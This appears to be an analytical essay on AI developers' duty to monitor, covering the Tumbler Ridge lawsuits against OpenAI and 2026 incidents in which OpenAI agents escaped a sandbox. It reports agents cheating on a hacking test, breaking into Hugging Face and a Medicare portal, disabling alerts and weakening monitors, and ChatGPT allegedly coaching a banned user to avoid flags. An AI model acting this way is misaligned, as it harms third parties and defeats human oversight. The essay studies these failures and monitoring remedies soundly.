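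O'Leary wrote that outside experts had begun helping OpenAI to refine its referral criteria "several months ago". The new criteria allow a referral even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automatic systems. On 23 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

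O'Leary did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have referred this account in time. This would have added little intrusion, because the company had already reviewed those accounts. European laboratories have a similar duty to search their records when they reclassify a genetic variant.

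### What the victims allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. People who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September, and the British Columbia government and the local school district have also sued. By November, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had 41 suits before her. The plaintiffs have not yet had to prove any of the allegations below.

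Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that, according to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The most serious allegation, added in the September complaints, is that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations factors played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended telling the police.

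The families also say that the ban was easy to evade. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes the lawsuit of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived severe gunshot wounds. Her lawyers say an OpenAI help page told people with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately with another email address or a "sub-address", a variant of the original address. A program can recognise many sub-addresses by deleting the part the user added, but it isn't publicly known whether Van Rootselaar used one.

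Checking whether a banned person has come back is a much narrower task than watching everyone. It involves only people whose conversations have already worried reviewers, and a ban achieves little without this check. A ban may even make matters worse, because the company loses sight of someone it was worried about. OpenAI had accepted the task by building a detection system, so the question for a court is how good that system had to be.

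In September, Mother Jones reported what the two accounts contained, according to Global News. On the first, Van Rootselaar had reportedly discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction and avoid real locations, so that she would "never get flagged again". If this is accurate, ChatGPT told a banned user how to evade OpenAI's monitoring. The company has a strong duty to look for that kind of fault, and it can have testers pose as banned users to do so without reading anybody's messages.

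### The case before Judge Corley

In September OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss the suits so that a court in British Columbia could hear them. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued that the witnesses and records are there, and that the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The victims' argument about warning the police depends on a California decision that would not bind a Canadian court. Corley is due to hear the motion on 17 December.

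On 18 November OpenAI also disputed the claims themselves. According to Infobae, it argued that it had no duty to tell the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that product liability does not apply because ChatGPT is an online service. The free-speech defence fits the complaints about what ChatGPT wrote better than the complaint that nobody at OpenAI called the police.

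OpenAI added that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. Because of that drop, an alarm based on the number of flagged messages could have stopped going off three months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, though the same kind of alarm would probably have caught the danger to Adam Raine.

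On 3 December Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT chats* (2026), she ordered their release on 8 December, except for material such as instructions for making weapons. She did not rule on whether OpenAI was negligent. But she described ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue", so any trial will concern those replies as well as the fact that OpenAI did not call the police.

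### Tarasoff v. Regents

The victims rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman the therapist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then ordered that no one take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

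American law does not normally require one adult to stop another from committing a crime. An exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim, and the court in *Tarasoff* held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. As Lior (2026) summarises the rule in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

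The court rejected the claim against the campus police officers because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, even though they knew about the threat and had dealt with Poddar in person. Knowing about a danger and having some ability to prevent it therefore did not create a legal duty. The officers satisfied premise 2 of the repaired argument, but the claim failed because premise 1 was not met.

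California later put the therapist's duty into a statute, under which therapists can be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim. They can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and four with neither rule. Therapists do not have to investigate patients who have given no sign of danger, although under the original decision they could be liable for missing signs that a competent colleague would have recognised.

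### Is OpenAI like a therapist?

Gebala's lawyers argue that OpenAI practised therapy without a licence and thereby created a special relationship with some users, including the shooter. They cite Altman's 2025 statement that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It says the standard for warning the authorities about a patient's credible threats should therefore not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

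OpenAI is right that it has no therapist's licence, but this doesn't settle whether it owed a duty to potential victims. California's statute mainly limits the liability of therapists, so a company the statute doesn't cover could still owe a similar duty under judge-made law. It would also be strange if a company could offer something like therapy and owe less to potential victims because it had no licence.

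A better argument for OpenAI is that its reviewers know much less than a therapist does. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient, and can ask what he meant, while a reviewer only reads what a stranger typed. Lior accepts that even therapists struggle to predict violence, and that this difficulty is a serious obstacle to any broad duty on AI companies. But a reviewer can search the exact text of months of conversation, which a therapist has to reconstruct from notes and memory.

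Lior nevertheless supports a limited duty, and she considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively easy case because people had reviewed the flagged account. She thinks the duty might be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, since the companies owe their users less confidentiality. That seems the weakest part of her case. Users tell chatbots the same secrets whether or not the law protects them, and weak legal protection is a poor reason to take away more of their privacy. Her limits on the duty are more persuasive. She expects companies would make unflagged conversations inaccessible, which would leave most users better protected than they are now.

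The families' biggest difficulty under Tarasoff is probably the requirement of an identifiable victim. A discussion of attacking a mall identifies no particular person, and the eventual victims were somewhere else. Lior notes that later courts have disagreed about how specifically a threat must identify a victim. The requirement makes sense for a duty to warn the victim, since nobody can warn an unknown person, but less sense for a duty to report a suspect to the police, who need to know who is making the threat more than whom it concerns.

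The families may not need to prove a special relationship. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, the law professor Eugene Volokh explains that Tarasoff is unusual because the therapist did not contribute to the harm. Somebody who does contribute already has a duty to take reasonable care. For example, a person who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk can be liable for the crash under the rule of negligent entrustment. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies or helped her avoid detection, OpenAI looks more like the car's lender than the therapist.

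This route still requires the families to show that the danger was foreseeable. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI thought the account dangerous enough to ban. The families will also have to show that a report or a better ban would probably have prevented the attack. In Tarasoff, the therapist called the police, but his patient still carried out the killing.

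Volokh himself is sceptical of Tarasoff and worries about where such duties lead. A car can detect erratic driving, and a smart speaker can pick up questions that might come from somebody planning a crime. He asks whether makers who have to take reasonable care not to help dangerous people must also have their products report drunk drivers and suspicious questions to the police. He suggests that legislators or judges may have to stop ordinary negligence law from pushing companies into spying on their customers.

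His examples mostly concern a duty to look for danger, so a court could hold OpenAI responsible for a threat its staff had reviewed and still not require carmakers to watch drivers. That distinction may not last, because Tarasoff also covers dangers that a therapist "should" have recognised. The next family could argue that a company should have read what its classifier flagged, or should have run a classifier.

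### False alarms and the referral threshold

A duty to report every flagged user would be a disaster. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a million is planning serious violence. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A classifier catches 99 per cent of the 1,200 planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else:

0.99 × 1,200 = 1,188 true alarms

0.001 × 1,199,998,800 ≈ 1,200,000 false alarms

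Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, although the classifier sounds almost perfect. Passing every alarm to the police would send them more than a million useless reports a week.

A second review changes this greatly. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the real planners they see and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the harmless users, and a more experienced team then checks the remaining cases with the same accuracy.

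| Stage | Real planners | Harmless users | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| After one review | 1,069 | 12,000 | 8% |
| After two reviews | 962 | 120 | 89% |

The two reviews remove 99.99 per cent of the false alarms but also miss 226 of the real planners that the classifier had found. Van Rootselaar's case may have been missed in this way. The first review would also need about 2,400 people, as many as it would take to assess every user who shows signs of suicidal planning. If a second AI model did the first review as accurately, 26 people could review the remaining cases, about 13,000 a week, and far fewer users would have a stranger read their conversations.

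The second review helps much less if both teams make the same mistakes, as with the yearly inspections of the Memphis bridge. The result also depends on what share of users are planning violence, which nobody knows. If it is only one in ten million, the two reviews leave about 96 real planners and the same 120 harmless users, so fewer than half of the reports are justified.

How sure should a company be before it calls the police? The Hand formula suggests an answer. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is really planning an attack, v the chance that the police prevent it, L the harm the attack would do, and C the harm that a needless police visit does to an innocent user. A report is worth making when

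p × v × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless visit, and the police prevent one attack in ten. The two sides are then equal when p is about 1 per cent. A classifier's flag alone puts p at only 0.1 per cent, but p is 8 per cent for a case that has survived one review, well above the threshold. In practice the threshold should be higher, since the police would prevent fewer attacks if they received 13,000 reports a week, and the formula leaves out people who stop confiding in a chatbot because it might report them. Even so, a company almost surely waits too long if it waits until it is nearly certain.

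In June 2025, OpenAI's test for telling the police required planning to be "imminent" as well as credible. Its reviewers may have been right that the planning was not imminent, since the attack was eight months away. A distant plan is less likely to end in an attack, because many people who talk about violence change their minds in that time. But the delay also gives the police, doctors and relatives more time to help, which raises v. Imminence is therefore a good test of whether to call an emergency number, but a poor test of whether to tell the police at all. The revised criteria no longer depend on a stated target, means and timing, but O'Leary still describes them as a test for "imminent and credible risk".

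The law may partly explain the emphasis on emergencies. The American Stored Communications Act restricts when some providers may disclose the contents of customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI cited the Act when it asked Corley to keep the conversations sealed, but she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, the Act left OpenAI free to report cases that fell below its threshold. It would help if legislators settled whether the Act applies, because a company can't have a duty to make a report that the law forbids.

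### Doe v. OpenAI

Human reviewers can also dismiss a serious threat that software has caught. A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 as Jane Doe says this happened with her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes her complaint. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

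In August 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day a human reviewer decided this was a mistake and restored the account, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was stalking. On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing more. The police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit for trial but later ordered his release because the state had been slow to move him from jail to a mental health facility, according to Doe's request for an emergency order, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026).

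If her description is accurate, the reviewer may have answered the wrong question. Someone checking whether a user is building a weapon of mass destruction could reasonably conclude that he isn't, and miss the evidence of stalking in the same account. Similarly, the contractor's staff at the Memphis bridge filmed a cracked girder but missed the crack because they were inspecting the cables.

Doe has a much stronger case than the Tumbler Ridge families that the victim was identifiable. Her name was allegedly in the conversations, and she told OpenAI who she was and what the user was doing. Her lawyers base one claim on negligent entrustment, arguing that OpenAI should not have kept giving ChatGPT to someone it knew was dangerous. They also want a court to make OpenAI warn people who are identified as targets in its own records.

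Her report matters for monitoring because it didn't reduce any other user's privacy. When a named person complains about a named stalker and supplies evidence, the chance that the danger is real is far higher than the one in 1,000 for the hypothetical classifier. A developer that receives such a report has little excuse not to read the accused user's recent conversations. It should make sure that somebody competent answers these reports before it builds a more sensitive classifier. Answering reports doesn't protect victims who don't know they are in danger, such as the children of Tumbler Ridge.

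### If seeing creates liability

The families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because it feared the consequences of reporting. According to Swissinfo's *Families of victims of the Canadian Tumbler Ridge massacre sue OpenAI* (2026), they claim that an alert would have "set a precedent" for contacting the police whenever the safety team found a user planning real violence, and that the public would then have learned how often that happened. OpenAI declined to comment on specific allegations when the families sued in April. It has consistently said that the account did not meet its threshold, and Kwon later denied that public relations played a part.

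A company can have good reason to worry about the precedent it sets by reporting an account, because it ought to treat similar accounts alike. Before it reports one, it should ask how many others it would then have to report. If most of them belong to novelists and angry teenagers, the criterion is bad. But the families allege that OpenAI's own investigators had found a credible threat. If the company often finds threats that credible, it should hire more staff and agree on a procedure with the police rather than stay silent because there are so many.

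A duty that covers only the threats a company has seen gives the company a reason to look for fewer threats. Suppose two companies each run a chatbot, and ten users of each chatbot would attack somebody in a given year. The first company's reviewers read the conversations of all ten users. They report nine, whom the police stop, but wrongly dismiss the tenth, who carries out an attack. The second company has no reviewers, and all ten attacks take place. If a company can be liable only for threats it has reviewed, victims can sue the first company over one attack and the second over none.

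Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, since companies now have clear evidence that serious harm occurs. But wilful blindness usually means that a person strongly suspects a particular fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. The term fits a manager who tells investigators not to open a file better than it fits a company that never hired investigators and knows only that some of its hundreds of millions of users must be dangerous. The Supreme Court held that general knowledge of this kind was not enough to make Twitter liable for helping terrorists.

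Basing liability on what the model did, as negligent entrustment partly does, improves the incentive to monitor. If both chatbots had given dangerous encouragement to all ten users, and the companies should have foreseen it, the second company would face ten lawsuits and the first would face one. Monitoring would then reduce a company's legal risk. This doesn't work when a user only mentions a plan and the model responds well, because the company has contributed nothing to the attack. The options in those cases are to impose a duty to know, like the one Lange proposes for users, or to accept that some companies will monitor less than others.

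Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should not be left to regulate themselves and that the law should require them to report violent threats. American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse offences, but it doesn't require them to search for such offences. A similar rule for violence wouldn't require companies to search for threats either, and it would be harder to apply because people will disagree about whether a conversation is a plan, a fantasy or a short story.

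A reporting law could also lead companies to report too many people. If a company risks a huge lawsuit when it fails to report an attacker, and nothing when it reports an innocent person, its safest policy is to report almost everybody its software flags. The police would then get the million false alarms that reviewers were supposed to remove. A better law would protect a company that reviewed a case promptly, used qualified people and recorded its reasons, whether or not it reported the case. Independent experts could then reread a random sample of dismissed cases, with the names removed, so that the protection didn't depend only on the company's own account of its work.

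## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: watching what systems do on their own

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concern how OpenAI's staff handled one user's messages. In June and July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without any user asking them to. OpenAI had built the agents, given them their tasks and recorded what they did, so it had far more control over them than over any user. It could also read most of the records without invading anyone's privacy.

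The agents ran mainly on models that OpenAI had not released. A monitoring duty that begins at sale, like the one medical device makers have, would not have covered them. But an agent can harm strangers before it is sold, so a developer should start monitoring it as soon as it could plausibly reach other people's computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded private code. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents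 off the internet.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages with others without permission, and agents using the internet when they shouldn't have | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant the messages were |
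| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage, which led them to a serious compromise of an internal system | They took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | They stopped the tests and investigated |

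Monitoring detected the agents' activity three times before the break-in, but the responders misinterpreted it and failed to stop it. In June they even knew which test the activity came from. They may have missed the danger because agents in a hacking test are expected to hack. The warning sign was that these agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems instead of the practice targets. A more sensitive alarm would not have helped, because the responders had already received an alarm and decided to carry on.

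OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a phrase also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the shorter account, it wrote "should have" instead, admitting that it ought to have responded earlier and not only that it was able to.

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not compare stolen credentials until 20 July, when they found that they were probably investigating the same incident. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people who say that the FBI had been alerted before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21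 July, after briefing the Trump administration, according to an unnamed source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It therefore disclosed its involvement within about a day of making the connection, which came nine days after the attack began.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident happened earlier but became known later. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them day by day.

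The agent got in before dawn on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

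OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A legal deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, would shorten only the time between OpenAI noticing the breach and reporting it.

The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. But the portal stayed online for at least a month after OpenAI learned of the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

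OpenAI's Jason Kwon explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that Kwon now thinks it better to inform people "even with partial information". He seems right, at least when the victim is the one being informed, because a premature warning to a government agency wastes an afternoon of its technicians' time, whereas a premature report to the police about a user can harm an innocent person.

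Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This strengthens the duty to monitor, because many organisations can't catch intruders themselves, as Hugging Face did, and the developer's records may then be the only evidence that anything happened. It also matters whom the developer notifies. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He added that OpenAI had since told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

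### Searching the old records

The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search its old records, and there it found the Medicare breach. A developer that discovers a new kind of failure should check whether it has happened before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search now goes back to November 2025. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

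Information Age reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day and uses some 7,000 specialised chips to process about 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, a year-long search would cost more than $180 million. That is a lot of money, but the developer pays it, whereas much of the harm falls on users when a company reads their conversations. The records do raise some privacy problems, since agents that copy other people's passwords and data leave copies in the developer's files. OpenAI should limit who can open those files, but it has no reason not to search them.

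Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably the search finds breaches. If there were two breaches and the search had a 60 per cent chance of finding each, it would miss both 16 per cent of the time. A developer that reports finding nothing should also report how often its search finds incidents that testers have planted in the records.

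### A monitor that OpenAI already had

Before July, OpenAI was already using automatic monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. Unlike the tug owner in 1928, who would have had to buy working radios, OpenAI already had good monitors.

Few examples in any field support the widening claim as well as this one, because all the premises of the repaired argument hold. OpenAI's own systems created the danger, so it had a standing duty to prevent the harm. It had the means, and using them would have taken mainly computing time. The sandbox was meant to make monitoring less necessary, but a developer that relies on a barrier has to check that it is holding.

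The agents' chain of thought would probably have been informative to a reviewer. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others read the same messages, wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to join in. OpenAI chose these extracts afterwards, so they don't show how often agents wrote down what they were doing. But a reviewer who saw them in time could hardly have mistaken the activity for an ordinary test.

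OpenAI could also have worked out where to look first. Before the attack, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An agent stuck on an apparently impossible task has more reason to try something forbidden. A developer with too few reviewers could check those agents first, and would not need a new detector to find them.

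### What OpenAI has measured and what it has promised

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, use tools during tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For its more powerful Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other tool use. The company also monitors sequences of actions. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole record before deciding whether to call a person.

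The company has tested some of this and only promised the rest.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The new system would have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the July escape, and more than 30 hours before the break-in | OpenAI replayed the recorded activity | How well it detects an unfamiliar kind of incident |
| It flagged another escape to the internet, in September, within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later | One real incident | How many incidents it missed |
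| Staff will pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false | A rule for staff | How often they follow it |
| Severe problems will trigger a shutdown without human approval | A stated goal | When it will work, and how reliably |
| Training will continue only after a safety case | An undertaking | Who will judge the case |

The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had used its investigation of the attack to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour, so they should be expected to do well. The September incident is better evidence because nobody knew about it beforehand, though it is only one case. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks and audits of current activity among the company's tests, and these should reveal more about dangers the monitors have not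 encountered before.

If staff had followed the 30-minute rule in July, they would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape. It is a strict rule, but it makes sense because a false alarm does so little damage. Suppose that pausing a test costs $10,000, a break-in costs $10 million, and a pause prevents half of the break-ins it might prevent. In the formula for reporting users to the police, C is then $10,000, L is $10 million and v is 0.5. The two sides are equal when

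p = 10,000 / (0.5 × 10,000,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.2%

Pausing an agent is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is real, because interrupting it for an hour does no harm that matters. With the same rate of false alarms, no company should send the police to 499 innocent people to find one attacker.

When an agent is used outside the company, IT Brief New Zealand reports, the user can review the case and let the agent continue after OpenAI's monitor pauses a long session. That is reasonable if only the user's own files are at risk, but less so if the agent is attacking a stranger's website, because the user wants the task finished and the stranger has no say. When other people are at risk, the developer should decide whether the agent continues.

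### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from older industries where failures can kill people. A safety case for training would require a developer to explain in advance why the next run is acceptably safe, instead of waiting for a monitor to show that it isn't. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", or evidence that the model does what its developers intend.

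A safety case for agents would probably combine a barrier with a monitor. Suppose that the sandbox fails in one run in 100,000, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, one run in a million ends in an escape that nobody notices:

(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 10) = 1 / 1,000,000

One unnoticed escape per million runs would mean 1,000 in a billion runs, and OpenAI's own review covered billions. Sandbox and monitoring failures may not be independent either, since a model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be harder to monitor. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring and turned off alerts, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A convincing safety case would have to show that agents can't interfere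 with the system that monitors them.

### What outsiders have been able to check

The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack and how the agents worked together, but excludes the observation in May, the decision on 27 June not to stop the test, and the response to the alert of 5 July. METR and Redwood could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI's staff had not stopped them.

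OpenAI also chose which incidents to make public. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that another group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI then acknowledged that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and pointed out that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The point about standards is fair, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owner that its software has taken over the site.

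On 16 September the company published a voluntary framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, along with six incident reports (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Australia's prime minister made the Medicare breach public about a week later. OpenAI was only partly responsible for the delay. Information Age quotes a text message in which the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". A victim may reasonably want time to repair a flaw before it becomes public, but an official may also want to avoid embarrassment, so somebody other than the developer and the victim should be able to set the date.

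Public authorities can compel a company to hand over information that a research group can only request. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents. The best evidence about the Medicare delay comes from papers that a senator asked the Australian government to release, though they show more about what happened inside the government than inside OpenAI. Outside evaluators would learn more if they could choose the period they examine, sample the raw records themselves, interview the staff who received the alerts, and publish without the company's approval. They would rarely need to see users' conversations for this.

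### Will agents stay readable?

The popular argument assumes that developers' means of watching keep improving. OpenAI's monitors did improve between July and October, but the systems they watch are changing too. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviewed the research literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups. They examined five sources of evidence about what a model is doing:

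- its outward behaviour
- its written chain of thought
- its internal activations and the circuits that produce them
- the design of its memory
- training that encourages it to report honestly

For each source, Taylor and colleagues asked which features today's monitoring depends on, how those features might degrade, and what developers could do to preserve them. They forecast that these features are likely to degrade unless developers intervene effectively. For example, people can read a model's chain of thought because models happen to reason in ordinary language, but a future model might do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read.

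Twenty-five interviews can't establish how fast this will happen, and experts who study a problem may be more worried about it than others. The study is stronger evidence that today's methods depend on features nobody has guaranteed than that those features will disappear. But OpenAI has already said that monitorability decreased in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September. Monitorability covers several abilities, so a decrease doesn't necessarily make every kind of monitor worse, but it shows that newer models aren't automatically easier to watch.

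Even a small decline in the detection rate can matter. Suppose that monitors catch 95 per cent of dangerous actions by one model and 80 per cent by its successor. The detection rate has fallen by less than a sixth, but the monitors now miss 20 of every 100 dangerous actions instead of five. If the new model is also used for four times as many tasks, and is as likely as the old one to do something dangerous in each, the number of missed actions rises sixteenfold.

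### A duty to keep systems readable

If a developer's duty to monitor depended only on its current ability, it would owe less as its systems became harder to monitor, even if its own choices had made them so. The rule that requires gas companies to build new pipelines with room for inspection devices exists to prevent this kind of excuse.

Jonas's argument also applies fully, because agents are gaining power to affect strangers while the ability to monitor them may be shrinking. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the features that monitoring depends on, design systems to preserve those features, and invest in new methods in case the current ones stop working.

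There are two serious objections to keeping models readable. The first is that a developer may have to give up some performance to do it, and a rival that doesn't may then overtake it. This is a good reason for a rule that applies to all developers, and perhaps for accepting a small loss of readability in a model that only summarises documents. It is a much weaker reason for giving a less readable model access to the internet. The second objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be its real reasoning. That is a reason to check the chain of thought against the record of the model's actions rather than discard it.

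A developer need not reject every improvement that makes a model harder to read, but before release it should measure how much readability is lost and compensate by monitoring the model another way or restricting what the model can do. If it can do neither, it should keep the more readable design.

### Is perfect monitoring impossible?

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can perfectly monitor an advanced AI system. He uses the word monitorability for something more demanding than being able to read what a system does. To him it means being able to observe, understand and predict a system well enough to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects and intervene before they occur. He writes this formally as

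M(A): I → P(U)

Here A is the system, I is the set of inputs it might receive, and U is the set of advanced capabilities it might turn out to have. P(U) is the set of all possible combinations of those capabilities, including none of them. For every input, a perfect monitor would have to pick the right combination in advance. With three possible capabilities there are eight combinations, and with 20 there are more than a million:

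2²⁰ = 1,048,576

An enormous number of possible outcomes doesn't by itself make prediction impossible, since weather forecasters face that too. Yampolskiy's case rests more on his claims that advanced systems are too complex for people to understand fully, that new behaviour can emerge from the interaction of well-understood parts, and that machines act faster than people can react. He thinks that using another AI as the monitor would not remove the difficulty.

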